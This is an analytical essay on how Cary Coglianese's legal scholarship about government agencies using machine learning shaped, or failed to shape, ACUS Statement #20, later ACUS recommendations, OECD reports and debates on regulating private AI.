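# The influence of Cary Coglianese's work on government use of AI

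## What Coglianese argued about machine learning in government

Cary Coglianese is a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how government agencies make and enforce rules. He founded and directs the university's Penn Program on Regulation, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, and the program publishes a daily online journal, *The Regulatory Review*. He has more than 200 publications, on subjects from climate policy to public participation in rulemaking, according to *Race and Regulation*, a podcast he hosts. Since 2017 he has written repeatedly about whether a US agency may let an algorithm make a decision that an official used to make, and he thinks existing law allows it under certain conditions.

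He made the case in two long articles with David Lehr, then a research affiliate of the program. *Regulating by Robot* (2017) works through the main constitutional and statutory objections. *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) discusses at length an objection the two had only sketched earlier, that government must be able to explain itself.

Congress writes statutes in fairly general terms and leaves agencies to fill in the details and apply them. Agencies do this mainly through rulemaking, which sets standards for everyone, and adjudication, which settles one person's case. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs both and lets people challenge most final agency actions in court. The Constitution adds further limits. All of this law developed on the assumption that humans make the decisions.

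Machine learning makes that assumption harder to sustain. In an ordinary regression, an analyst chooses the variables and the form of the equation, and the computer only works out the weights. A machine-learning algorithm searches for useful combinations of variables without that guidance. Its designers supply past cases with known outcomes (the training data) and a mathematical goal (the objective function), such as minimizing wrong predictions. They then check the result on past cases they held back (the test data). The predictions are often more accurate than a regression's but harder to explain. One common method, the random forest, combines the outputs of hundreds or thousands of decision trees, and inspecting one tree reveals nothing about how the whole forest predicts. The patterns an algorithm finds also do not establish causes. Coglianese and Lehr give the hypothetical example of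 a tax-fraud model that predicts better by using the third letter of a taxpayer's surname.

Coglianese and Lehr argue that most government uses of machine learning raise few legal problems. The Postal Service, for example, uses it to read handwritten zip codes. Agencies already have broad discretion over whom to inspect, and may even choose at random, so they may also choose with an algorithm. Officials also face little legal risk when they treat a score as one input and have independent reasons for their decision. Coglianese and Lehr focus on the harder cases, in which the algorithm's output determines a decision that a court can review. They reason that if the law permits these uses, it also permits the lesser ones.

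In a hypothetical case, an algorithm at the Social Security Administration processes the medical and work records of a woman receiving federal disability benefits, forecasts that she no longer qualifies, and ends her benefits without any official exercising judgment on her file. In 2019 Coglianese and Lehr reported that the agency was using machine learning only to help with quality checks on disability claims and that people kept the final say, but they expected the role of machine learning to grow. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) uses the agency's AI tools for disability cases as one of its two main examples of AI moving to the center of state power.

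### Delegation

The Constitution vests all legislative powers in Congress, so under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may give an agency rulemaking authority only with an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Courts have applied this test loosely. The Supreme Court has upheld an instruction to act in the "public interest", and it has struck down statutes on this ground only during the New Deal. Coglianese and Lehr note that an algorithm cannot run without an objective function, which someone has to write in exact, measurable terms. They reason that if "public interest" is definite enough, a quantified goal must be too.

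In the disability case, the agency might aim to minimise wrong decisions under the statutory definition of disability and specify how many wrongful awards it will accept to avoid one wrongful denial. Human adjudicators also make that trade-off, but they seldom put a number on it.

The argument has a gap, because the nondelegation doctrine limits what Congress may do, but it is usually the agency that will make the objective function precise. The Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that an agency cannot rescue an unlawfully vague statute by adopting its own narrower reading. Coglianese and Lehr mostly discuss cases in which Congress knowingly authorises algorithms and, they assume, writes suitable goals into the law. They concede that an agency is more likely to turn to algorithms under an older statute. The gap matters little for the disability benefit,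 because the Social Security Act already defines disability in some detail.

The Supreme Court once condemned a grant of lawmaking power to private firms as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", and a grant to a machine might seem even worse. Coglianese and Lehr answer that private parties are objectionable delegates because they pursue their own interests, which an algorithm does not have. Officials also write the algorithm's specification and can switch the system off. Coglianese and Lehr further argue that an algorithm is a measuring instrument. A federal appeals court let the Federal Communications Commission base limits on radio-station ownership partly on market measurements from a private company, Arbitron, because the Commission itself still judged the public interest. Similarly, Food and Drug Administration officials do not delegate power to a thermometer when they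 use it to find the best temperature for storing fish.

Coglianese and Lehr also used the thermometer comparison to address a narrower question, whether a statute that empowers "the Secretary" to decide lets the Secretary rely on software. They relied partly on *Chevron* deference, the rule that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and warned that the rule might change. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Coglianese and a co-author argued in a December 2025 article that the ruling preserved *Chevron*'s core. Even so, an agency would now be unwise to assume that a court will accept its view that an old statute permits automated decisions.

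### Due process

Procedural due process is the constitutional requirement that government follow fair procedures before taking away a protected interest, such as a benefit someone already receives. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must have the chance to appear in person before the official who decides whether to cut them off. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability payments after reviewing paperwork and hold a hearing only afterwards. Under the *Mathews* test, courts now weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error (and how far extra safeguards would reduce it), and the government's interest, including cost.

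The woman's need for the money is the same whether a person or an algorithm decides. The government saves a great deal if it can skip hearings before cutting payments in a very large program. So the outcome depends mostly on the risk of error, where Coglianese and Lehr think algorithms have an advantage because test data yield an error rate before the system is used on anyone. They reviewed the case law to see what error rates courts had tolerated. In *Mathews* the reversal rate on appeal was 3.3 percent, which the Court found low. A district court later accepted 4.4 percent. Courts rejected rates of around 50 percent and above. Opinions on the rates in between follow no clear pattern. One court called 18.96 percent a "slight" risk, while a dissenting Supreme Court justice cited 11.67 percent as a high one. Coglianese and Lehr infer that an algorithm with an error rate below 5 percent would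 presumably satisfy a court.

They acknowledge that these numbers are not directly comparable. Reversal rates cover only people who appeal, so the true error rate in human systems is higher, and an algorithm's test error measures something different. They propose a pilot period in which the agency waits between forecast and cut-off, lets people ask for a hearing, and counts the reversals. Disability cases raise another problem, because the "known outcomes" in the data would presumably be earlier rulings by human adjudicators. A low error rate would then show that the software agrees with the adjudicators, but not that either is right.

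The woman must also be able to contest the decision, and Coglianese and Lehr think this may be the more substantial problem. She cannot easily find out which record led to the denial of her claim, and neither she nor her lawyer is likely to know enough statistics to examine the model. They would move much of the scrutiny to an earlier public rulemaking on the system's design, with an expert committee or peer review. They also allow that *Goldberg* might still rule out machine learning for state welfare benefits. *Mathews* concerned the timing of a hearing, so it lends little support to a system that never offers one.

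### Giving reasons

Coglianese distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Fishbowl transparency is public access to government information and meetings, of the kind the Freedom of Information Act provides. Reasoned transparency is government giving adequate reasons for its decisions. Complaints about secret algorithms mostly concern fishbowl transparency, and Coglianese and Lehr consider those problems neither new nor hard to fix, because an agency can have a vendor waive its trade-secret claims by contract or build the software in-house. In their view, the black-box problem, the difficulty of explaining how an algorithm reaches its results, is a distinctive threat only to reasoned transparency.

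Due process entitles a person to some explanation of why an agency decided against her. Under arbitrary and capricious review, courts also set aside agency action that lacks adequate reasons, and they look for a rational connection between the facts the agency found and the choice it made. Coglianese and Lehr argue that an agency can meet these demands by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. In the earlier article, they said this involves disclosing the objective function, the optimisation method and the input variables. They rely mainly on the deference courts show agencies on technical matters. They cite the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's count of 64 Supreme Court cases since 1982 that applied the arbitrary and capricious test; agencies won more than 90 percent of them.

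The thermometer comparison, which they had used for delegation, also applies to giving reasons. An official who can show that an instrument is well designed and has passed its tests does not have to explain each reading. Under that approach, the disability claimant would get a notice stating what the program predicts, which of her records it used and how accurate it was in testing. She could correct a wrong date or add a missing diagnosis, but she would not learn which facts decided her case.

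The main question is whether that is enough. The deference cases do not quite answer it, because they mostly concern forecasts behind general rules and she wants to know about her own case. By 2019, courts had ruled both ways. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a defendant's objection to a secret risk score used at his sentencing, because he could check the answers and public records behind it. (The tool was apparently not machine learning, and the score was only one factor in the sentence.) In 2017, a federal court in Texas let Houston teachers go to trial over secret performance ratings, which it called a "mysterious 'black box,' impervious to challenge". Coglianese and Lehr take the Texas ruling as a sign that too little fishbowl transparency can leave an agency unable to give reasons. They also expect the problem to ease as technical methods of explanation improve.

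### Equal protection

The Constitution bars the federal government from discriminating by race or sex without strong justification, but a challenger has to prove that officials intended to discriminate, and direct evidence of intent is rare. If an algorithm ended benefits for Black recipients more often than for white ones, that gap alone would not violate the Constitution.

Coglianese and Lehr go further and argue that an agency may often use race or sex as an input to an algorithm without triggering heightened scrutiny, the demanding review courts apply to suspect classifications. The schemes the Supreme Court has distrusted helped or hurt everyone in a group alike, as when a university added twenty points to the score of every applicant from an underrepresented minority. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one variable depends on all the others, so being a woman might raise one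 person's forecast and lower another's. They argue that because nobody can predict the effect of including the variable, its inclusion is poor evidence of intent to harm. Leaving race out can also make predictions less accurate for a minority, since a single rule for everybody tends to fit the majority best.

The equal protection argument is the boldest part of the 2017 article and probably the least secure. Coglianese and Lehr expected that some courts would treat any explicit use of race as suspect, and the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions makes that more likely. Their reasoning also has the awkward consequence that the harder a system is to inspect, the safer its owner is from a finding of discriminatory intent. They do, however, call disproportionate impact perhaps the most acute of the policy concerns and urge agencies to reduce it even where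 the Constitution does not require them to.

### The human alternative, and the conditions

Much of Coglianese's argument rests on comparing algorithms with existing human decision-making, rather than with an attentive, impartial official who can explain every step. He wrote *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* in 2020 for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure. The report described the real choice as "digital algorithms versus human algorithms", with no "Platonic ideal" on offer. He uses "human algorithms" to mean the ways people and organisations already reach decisions, which can also be opaque and biased. Officials tire, forget, fix on the first number they see and carry racial biases they do not notice. Coglianese and Lai start from the same kinds of human error in *Assessing Automated Administration*.

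The question for the disability claimant, then, is whether a busy examiner would have judged her file any better. That seems the right question, but answering it for a particular program takes more than general findings about human bias. Sometimes the human process is plainly better. Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, describe how Arkansas replaced nurses' home visits with an algorithm that cut an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems".

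Coglianese finds no categorical legal bar to machine learning in government, but he insists that legality depends on the particular use. The purpose has to be proper. Coglianese and Lehr say that an agency breaks the law if it hides its automation and has no valid independent reasons for its decisions. The agency also has to validate the system and keep enough expertise on staff to question contractors, and its senior officials need to understand choices that they might otherwise leave to a junior analyst. Coglianese and Lehr add that even a lawful system may be a bad idea if it makes people feel that the government has reduced them to data points. Under this view, a disability algorithm with published specifications, a record of pilot testing and a human hearing on request would have a fair chance of being lawful, though the same software might well fail if it were untested and secret.

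In 2017 Coglianese and Lehr also thought agencies would need guidance on when such systems were worth adopting, and they named ACUS first among the bodies that might help write it.

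## The two ACUS reports and the 2020 statement

ACUS had research on the subject under way by early 2019. Its members are senior federal officials, academics and private-sector experts, who vote on recommendations that no agency has to follow. ACUS also pays for research without endorsing it, and each of the two AI reports it published in 2020 carries a note that the views are the authors' own. A team from Stanford and New York University (NYU) finished one in February, and Coglianese finished the other in December. The timing is consistent with the suggestion Coglianese and Lehr made in 2017, but neither is among the more than a dozen scholars and officials whom the Stanford and NYU team thanks by name.

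### What agencies were already using

In *Government by Algorithm* (2020), Engstrom, Ho and colleagues tried to count federal agencies' uses of machine learning, which nobody had done properly. They started with an ACUS directory of about 300 federal bodies and dropped military and intelligence organisations and most bodies with fewer than 400 employees, which left 142. They tried surveying officials through ACUS but found it more reliable to search the web agency by agency, which they did between January and August 2019. They counted a "use case" whenever an agency had deployed, or considered deploying, machine learning for a core function.

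*Government by Algorithm* found 157 use cases at 64 agencies, or 45 percent of the agencies studied. That percentage overstates actual use because it includes agencies that were only planning to use AI. Only a third of the use cases were fully deployed, and about 7 percent of the agencies accounted for 70 percent of all use cases. Agency staff had built 53 percent of the tools themselves. Contractors had supplied a third, and the rest came from prize competitions or partnerships with universities and other outside groups. The in-house share lends some support to Coglianese and Lehr's suggestion that agencies could avoid trade-secret disputes by writing their own software.

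The team's computer scientists rated 12 percent of the use cases as high in sophistication. That figure is uncertain because they could not find enough public documentation to rate 61 percent of the cases. Of the cases they could rate, 31 percent were high. Their scale was also fairly demanding, since they counted a well-tuned random forest as medium even though such a model is already hard to explain.

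The researchers interviewed officials for the seven case studies, mainly because they had learned so little from public documents. The cases range from facial recognition at the border to self-driving mail trucks. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, a random forest model trained on past filings helps staff identify which of more than 7,000 companies may be manipulating their earnings. Staff consider its output alongside other material. At the Social Security Administration, a lawyer who had taken up programming designed Insight, a program that checks draft disability decisions for more than 30 kinds of error, such as a citation to a legal provision that does not exist.

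A person still decides in both examples, unlike with software that ends a woman's benefits on its own. Coglianese and Lehr had considered such supporting uses legally safe as long as the official has independent reasons. Engstrom and colleagues are less comfortable with them because they worry about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer even when it is wrong. They suggest that adjudicators might come to review cases only to clear Insight's flags. When the agency's inspector general surveyed adjudicators, 20 percent said the flagged errors were inaccurate and 35 percent said they had no way to send feedback. If officials do defer to these tools, there is little practical difference between a tool that advises and one that decides.

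### Prospective benchmarking

Prospective benchmarking is the proposal that bears most directly on Coglianese's argument. An agency would set aside a random sample of cases and have people decide them without the tool. The Social Security Administration would switch Insight off for those files, and investigators at the Securities and Exchange Commission would look into some companies without seeing any risk scores. The agency would then compare the results with those from cases where the tool was on. Because the cases are assigned at random, a large difference between the two groups most likely comes from the tool. Engstrom and colleagues expect the comparison to expose bias and excessive deference, and to let agencies check software they have bought. The human decisions would also provide new training data.

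Benchmarking would supply, for a particular program, the comparison with human decision-making that Coglianese relies on. It goes further than the pilot period he and Lehr had proposed, because it can continue after the system is in regular use and does not depend on who asks for a hearing. But if the software grants 60 percent of disability claims and examiners working alone grant 50 percent, the agency knows only that the software changes outcomes, and someone still has to work out which decisions are better. Engstrom and Ho developed the idea in their separate article, and the endnote for it credits them, not Coglianese.

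Engstrom and colleagues offer two other options: an oversight board, either inside each agency or over all of them, and required public comment on some tools before agencies use them. They point out that any program that labels people "high risk" needs a cut-off score, and that moving the cut-off to reduce wrongful accusations means missing more violators, and vice versa. They think the public should have a say in that choice. Coglianese and Lehr had made much the same observation about objective functions.

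### Deciding when to use machine learning

Coglianese wrote his report for a project of the ACUS chairman's office. He drew on research about human judgment, on uses of machine learning in business and medicine, and on his earlier legal work, but did not survey agencies. Only about a dozen of the report's 74 pages cover the law, and there he reaches the same conclusion he had reached with Lehr. The opening part, on the failings of human decision-makers, is longer, and Alicia Lai, later his co-author on *Assessing Automated Administration*, made major contributions to it. He then describes what machine learning might improve (accuracy, capacity, speed and consistency) and seven worries about it, including cybersecurity and abuse of power.

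The last part is new. It guides officials deciding whether to automate a task through three main considerations. First, the task should have a well-defined objective, come up repeatedly, and have plenty of data available. If these preconditions hold, officials should then ask whether machine learning would produce better outcomes than the people now doing the work. Finally, they need to consider the legal risks and whether the public will accept the change.

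Disability benefits show how much work it can take to meet the preconditions. The task is repetitive, and the statutory definition of disability gives the agency an objective of sorts. Data also seem plentiful. Engstrom and colleagues report an estimate that the Social Security Administration holds more than 14 petabytes, but the data are spread across roughly 200 databases, and many of the medical records are PDF files in no standard format. An official using Coglianese's guide would need that sort of detail, which his own report was not designed to collect. Benchmarking could answer the guide's question about outcomes. The two reports complement each other rather well, although neither team designed them as a pair.

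### Citations in both directions

Engstrom and colleagues cite Coglianese and Lehr in at least five endnotes. In the introduction, they cite *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, alongside work by the law professor Danielle Citron, for the point that better AI is pushing agencies toward full automation. They also list it as further reading in the study of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In Part III, which deals with law and policy, they quote it on how policy choices are hidden in mathematical ones. They also use it to illustrate one approach to transparency, in which government describes in general terms what drives a model's predictions. Coglianese and Lehr think the law requires something close to this. But Engstrom and colleagues also present a rival approach, which would make agencies use simpler models, and say that no single best solution has emerged.

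The remaining citation is a criticism. Engstrom and colleagues write that academic debate has focused on constitutional due process, although courts prefer to avoid constitutional rulings and will settle most disputes under statutes. They say that far less work examines the statutes, and that this work "offers mostly a surface-level tour of potentially applicable doctrines." The endnote lists *Regulating by Robot* along with an article by Citron and a book chapter by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court. Cuéllar was also one of the report's four lead authors, so the criticism covers his own work too.

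The remark is fairer to the 2017 article than to Coglianese's work as a whole. Coglianese and Lehr had discussed arbitrary and capricious review at length in a 2019 article, which this endnote leaves out. Still, Engstrom and colleagues do raise more specific statutory questions. One concerns *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that judges generally may not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The usual worry is that judges cannot reconstruct how officials divide scarce resources among cases. An enforcement algorithm contains those priorities, so it might give judges something to review. The algorithm might even count as a "rule" that the agency must open to public comment.

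None of the five citations is for Coglianese's main conclusion. Engstrom and colleagues say agencies still have to confront "whether the use of AI is even permitted", and they take no general position on that question.

Coglianese cites their report twice in his introduction, both times as evidence that governments already use these tools. He does not discuss their legal analysis there or respond to the remark about surface-level tours.

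### The drafting of Statement #20

ACUS set up a committee in late 2020 to turn this research into advice. The earliest agenda on the project page, ACUS's *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is for October 23, four days after the date on Coglianese's *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning (Draft Report)* (2020). The committee therefore had his draft almost from the start. But ACUS staff, not Coglianese, wrote the *Draft Statement on Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence 11.6.20* (2020) that the committee used as a starting point for discussion. They posted it before the committee or its consultants had reviewed it.

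Two more drafts followed in November, and the committee met again on December 4. In his final report, dated December 8, Coglianese thanks committee members for their comments, so the committee had some influence on him as well. ACUS received ten written comments on the project, seven of them from people within the organisation, including its acting chairman. About a week before the plenary session, the statement still needed approval from ACUS's Council to go on the agenda, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Next Week's 73rd Plenary Session (ACUS Update)*. The members adopted it at the session, held on December 16 and 17. Announcing the vote, ACUS (2020) said the statement drew on its existing work on AI, including the two reports.

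Mark Thomson and John Cooney, both of ACUS, explained the resulting statement in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Agencies*, published in The Regulatory Review. Coglianese's program at Pennsylvania publishes that journal, but the account does not favour him. They write that the committee included dozens of ACUS members as well as outside experts, met four times, and drew on both reports. The ten-page statement covers nine topics, and for each one ACUS names risks and suggests ways to reduce them. ACUS does not tell agencies how to weigh those risks against gains such as efficiency. On decisional authority, for example, it warns that staff may trust a tool too much, but gives no test for when an agency has handed over too much of a decision. Thomson and Cooney regard that as a policy question for each agency.

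How much of this came from Coglianese? One way to check is to set the nine topics beside the headings in the two reports.

| Topic in Statement #20 | Engstrom and colleagues | Coglianese |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency and accountability | Transparency and explainability |
| Harmful bias | Bias, disparate treatment and disparate impact | Bias |
| Technical capacity | Building internal capacity | Adequate expertise |
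| Obtaining AI systems | External sourcing | No heading of its own |
| Data | Data capacity | Data storage and processing |
| Privacy | Discussed under data collection | Privacy |
| Security | Data security | Cybersecurity |
| Decisional authority | Discussed under hearing rights | Delegation and accountability |
| Oversight | Discussed under transparency, with a proposed board | No heading of its own |

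Most of the topics appear in both reports, and any competent committee would probably have listed them anyway. Thomson and Cooney say that scholars had debated these concerns for years. The topics of buying and overseeing AI systems look more like contributions from the Stanford and NYU team. Privacy and decisional authority are closer to Coglianese's headings, but this is weak evidence of his influence.

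The wording also provides little evidence of Coglianese's influence. Thomson and Cooney write in their essay, not in the statement itself, that AI tools could "hollow out" an agency's human expertise, and Engstrom and colleagues had used the same verb for the same danger. One passage that ACUS later quoted from the statement refers to "improving the quality, consistency, and predictability of agencies' decisions." Consistency is one of Coglianese's four advantages of machine learning, while Engstrom and colleagues open with lower costs and better decisions, so the passage could draw on either report or neither.

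The parts of the report that are distinctively Coglianese's are a better test of his influence. Its final part covers when an agency should deploy machine learning. Thomson and Cooney say that some readers will want guidance on that, and that the committee "made a conscious choice to avoid those questions." So the committee had a decision guide but adopted a list of considerations instead. Coglianese's long comparison with human failings has no counterpart among the nine topics. Thomson and Cooney also don't mention benchmarking, the other report's most specific idea, so the committee may have passed over that too.

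The statement is compatible with Coglianese's legal view, since ACUS would hardly advise agencies on using tools it thought unlawful. But Engstrom and colleagues had also rejected "facile calls for prohibition", and their report discusses legal doctrine too. The decision to leave the balance to each agency resembles Coglianese's case-by-case approach, but Engstrom and colleagues also argue that the right degree of transparency varies with the task. Thomson and Cooney explain the decision without referring to either report: agencies have different priorities, and detailed advice about fast-changing tools would soon be out of date. ACUS commissioned Coglianese and the committee used his work, but the published account contains no evidence that any passage would have read differently without him.

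### Later recommendations

ACUS has since issued more specific advice. A 2022 recommendation covers automated legal guidance, meaning software that helps explain the law to the public. A 2023 recommendation, *Using Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules*, covers finding outdated rules. Catherine Sharkey, a lead author on the Stanford and NYU report, wrote the underlying study, according to NYU Law. The recommendation cites her study, that report and Statement #20, but not Coglianese.

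The 2023 advice is also much more cautious than Coglianese's earlier writing. He had written that machine learning, combined with simulations, might one day help select the best of several rules that people had drafted. ACUS covered only tasks such as spotting redundant rules, typographic errors and broken cross-references. It declined to address whether agencies should use software to identify rules that need strengthening or repeal to serve a statute's goals, because the risks and benefits were still unclear.

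ACUS's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) quotes Engstrom and colleagues on the "substantial inroads" AI has made in enforcement. It then cites page 31 of Coglianese's report with "accord", the legal signal for another source that agrees. The *Algorithmic Tools Enforcement Draft Recommendation 2024.09.30* (2024) had already cited both reports.

Coglianese begins his review of current government uses on page 31, and in his introduction he refers readers to Engstrom and colleagues on that subject, so ACUS may be citing him partly for something he learned from them. ACUS does not cite him for any of the eight pieces of advice in the recommendation, such as telling a company when an algorithm gave the agency a meaningful basis for acting against it. One piece of advice, that agencies consider how a tool will affect the public's view of their fairness, does resemble his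 guide. But Engstrom and colleagues had also warned that political support would disappear if people came to think the systems were rigged. ACUS had a new study by Michael Karanicolas for this project and took much of the background from recent White House guidance.

*The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement* (The Regulatory Review, June 2025) covered the enforcement recommendation and traced it to the Karanicolas study. ACUS then turned mostly to other matters. At its first plenary session of 2026, it adopted four recommendations, on government records, temporary rules, the management of adjudication offices and cooperation with state, tribal and local governments (*Adoption of Recommendations*, 2026). It adopted four more at the next session, including one on paying recurring benefits that an agency has already awarded. AI does not appear in any of the eight titles.

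## Use by other US agencies, the OECD and regulators abroad

Few official documents outside ACUS show the influence of Coglianese's work. There are no known citations of it by three US bodies that might be expected to cite it: the Office of Management and Budget, which instructs agencies on the president's behalf, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits them for Congress, and the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress. These bodies have published so much on AI, however, that a citation may well exist. They also have less use for legal theory than ACUS does. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for instance, covers the requirements that federal laws, executive orders and related guidance place on agencies, which can be described without a legal scholar's view of what the Constitution permits.

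*Regulating Machine Learning* (Coglianese 2023) cites GAO's 2021 framework for AI accountability and ACUS's Statement #20 as examples of federal documents that set out general principles for using AI tools.

Journalists still turn to Coglianese on government use of AI. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) includes him in its coverage of a panel where experts warned that agencies using AI to cut regulations could run greater legal risks. Such coverage is evidence of his standing, but it doesn't show whether any agency has followed his advice.

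### One citation from the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises governments on policy, cites Coglianese in its 2025 report *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* for the point that machine-learning algorithms "need to be updated regularly to remain reliable." The citation appears in the passage on inspections in the chapter *AI in regulatory design and delivery*. That chapter covers regulators' own use of AI for tasks such as drafting rules, estimating what they will cost businesses and choosing whom to inspect.

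The OECD cites Coglianese's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a short essay in The Regulatory Review, for the advice to update models so that they stay reliable. The essay is the only entry under his name among the more than 300 in the OECD's reference list. The point is minor, and he didn't put it quite that way. He wrote that an algorithm's performance can change when its data change, and that developers keep replacing models with better ones. The OECD's advice is a sensible inference from this, but the OECD seems to have drawn it for itself.

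Coglianese's essay is also an odd choice of source, because it is mainly about how governments should regulate private uses of AI, while the OECD chapter is about regulators' own use of it. His articles with Lehr are much closer to that subject, but the OECD doesn't cite them or take up their legal conclusion. The OECD thinks that many governments may lack the legal structures to use AI in regulation with confidence, and that opaque systems make human oversight necessary. Coglianese and Lehr think existing US law can accommodate even some systems that make decisions without a person. These positions don't strictly conflict, because the OECD is addressing many legal systems, but the chapter gives readers no indication of Coglianese's view.

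An earlier OECD report, *Data-Driven, Information-Enabled Regulatory Delivery* (2021), overlaps more with Coglianese's work on government use of AI but shows no sign of drawing on it. The report describes projects in three Italian regions. In Lombardy, machine learning helped identify the construction sites most likely to break safety rules. Trento was developing software to rate businesses by risk, and Campania was improving a system for planning food-safety inspections. Choosing whom to inspect was among the uses that Coglianese and Lehr had considered legally safe. But the Italian government had requested the project, and the European Commission had paid for it. The opening chapter, which makes the general case for these tools, doesn't cite Coglianese and relies largely on the OECD's own publications and on research by Florentin Blanc, the report's lead author.

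The Italian experience is relevant to his argument about objective functions. The OECD found that machine learning could help predict which businesses would break the rules, but that it was still difficult to predict how much harm a violation would do. An inspectorate that optimises for finding violations may therefore send its staff to places where violations do little harm, even if its predictions are accurate.

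Coglianese has had some contact with the OECD's regulatory staff. He contributed a chapter on management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan for their own risks, to a 2010 book on risk and regulatory policy. Nikolai Malyshev, who headed the OECD's Regulatory Policy Division in 2021, co-edited the book. The Regulatory Review later published a nine-part series on the OECD's *Regulatory Policy Outlook 2021*. In one essay, *A Regulatory Reboot Cannot Neglect Artificial Intelligence*, Nicoletta Rangone, a law professor at LUMSA University in Rome, urged the OECD to say more about AI in rulemaking.

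Coglianese and the OECD's staff evidently move in the same professional circles, but the series mostly presented the OECD's ideas to his journal's readers. Rangone, who doesn't work for the OECD, doesn't mention him. She credits an OECD publication on inspections with influencing practice in Italy and leading some regions to use AI successfully in choosing whom to inspect. Such an account would be stronger evidence of Coglianese's influence, but none connects his work to anything the OECD has recommended.

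### Regulating AI in private hands

The essay the OECD cites is a shortened version of *Regulating Machine Learning*. It belongs to a second line of Coglianese's work, which is about how government regulates other people's algorithms. He starts from how varied those algorithms are. Hospitals use them to detect cancer, airlines to fly planes and shops to recommend products. Their designs also differ, a single product may combine several models, and developers keep changing them. He argues that an algorithm by itself is only mathematics, so the case for regulating it depends on its use. For example, a self-driving car may endanger pedestrians, while pricing software may help shops avoid competing.

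When Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, called for a dedicated AI regulator, Coglianese replied that no single agency could ever know enough about stock trading, medical devices and cars at once. He preferred to give existing agencies more expertise in data science. The federal road-safety agency, for example, had already ordered manufacturers to report crashes involving automated vehicles and prodded Tesla to recall more than 350,000 cars over their driver-assistance software. He conceded that some problems would fall between agencies, as the harms of social media algorithms largely had. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that Congress had still not created any broad authority to regulate AI and had mostly passed narrower provisions. That is consistent with his advice, but congressional inaction is easy to explain without his influence.

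He then considers what kind of rule an agency should write. For software that looks for cancer in medical scans, for example, a prescriptive rule would specify how the manufacturer must design and train the software, but regulators will almost never know enough to do that well. A performance standard would set a result, such as the largest share of tumours the software may miss, and leave the method to the manufacturer. Coglianese accepts that this can work when officials can test the whole system from outside. But even with safety, he asks, "Exactly how safe is safe enough?", and he doubts that officials can often define fairness or explainability precisely enough to measure it.

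The remaining option is management-based regulation, which Coglianese has studied since at least 2003. The manufacturer would have to look for ways its software might fail, write a plan to prevent those failures, train its staff, monitor the results and keep records. Sometimes an outside auditor would check the work. Governments already regulate food safety and the security of chemical plants this way, because the hazards vary so much from site to site. The regulator doesn't need to know as much as the firm or measure every outcome.

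Coglianese acknowledges the weaknesses of such rules. He cites research in other fields that found firms reduced risks under them, but the evidence on long-term effects is less clear, and he worries that the plans may become routine paperwork. He wants regulators to become able to judge how well firms manage their risks. That seems right, but it removes part of the advantage, since regulators would need to know a good deal about cancer software to tell a good plan for it from a bad one.

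He finds the same approach in three official texts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, had published a voluntary framework for organisations to anticipate and manage the risks of their AI. Canada required its federal agencies to assess the impact of automated systems before letting them replace human decision-makers. The European Union had proposed similar duties for companies and public bodies. All three texts are older than his 2023 article, which only classifies them, so their inclusion doesn't show that he influenced them. Their drafters could have known his earlier research, but he doesn't claim that they did.

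Coglianese wrote *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) with Colton Crum, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Notre Dame. They argue that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make AI's variety harder to manage because one model can do so many things. This strengthens the case against a single detailed rule. It also makes management-based regulation harder, since a developer can't easily plan for uses it hasn't thought of.

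Their other 2025 article, *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, criticises the popular comparison of AI regulation to guardrails. Coglianese and Crum argue that guardrails suit a known road, but AI is too varied and changes too quickly to follow a fixed path. They also argue that rigid barriers would limit its benefits. They favour management-based regulation, which they compare to a leash because it allows movement under supervision. Their argument is stronger against detailed design rules than against bans on particular uses. The EU's AI Act prohibits some kinds of social scoring, for example, and officials can recognise a prohibited use without knowing how to build the algorithm behind it.

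### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that governments should license private companies to regulate AI firms. It uses Coglianese's categories of regulation but rejects the approach he favours. Its definitions of performance-based and management-based regulation cite a 2003 work with Coglianese as lead author, along with other scholars. On the wider shift away from prescriptive rules, it cites a 2011 work he wrote with Carrigan. The paper is not an official document; Gillian Hadfield was then at the University of Toronto and OpenAI, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic.

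Using those categories, Hadfield and Clark read the existing rules much as Coglianese does. They find that almost all AI regulation, in both Europe and North America, is management-based, but they judge it inadequate. The proposed EU law, they say, would make firms manage risk but would not set how much risk is acceptable. Private standards organisations, whose committees consist mostly of industry experts, would fill in the details. Hadfield and Clark had to pay about $2,500 to read the 14 AI standards that one such body had issued by the summer of 2022, and had to agree not to share them. One of the standards covers bias, which they consider a matter for law and democratic politics rather than for engineers. Coglianese had offered Canada's rule requiring impact assessments as an example of management-based regulation, but they report that, as of 2023, only four Canadian agencies had carried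 out the assessments, five in all.

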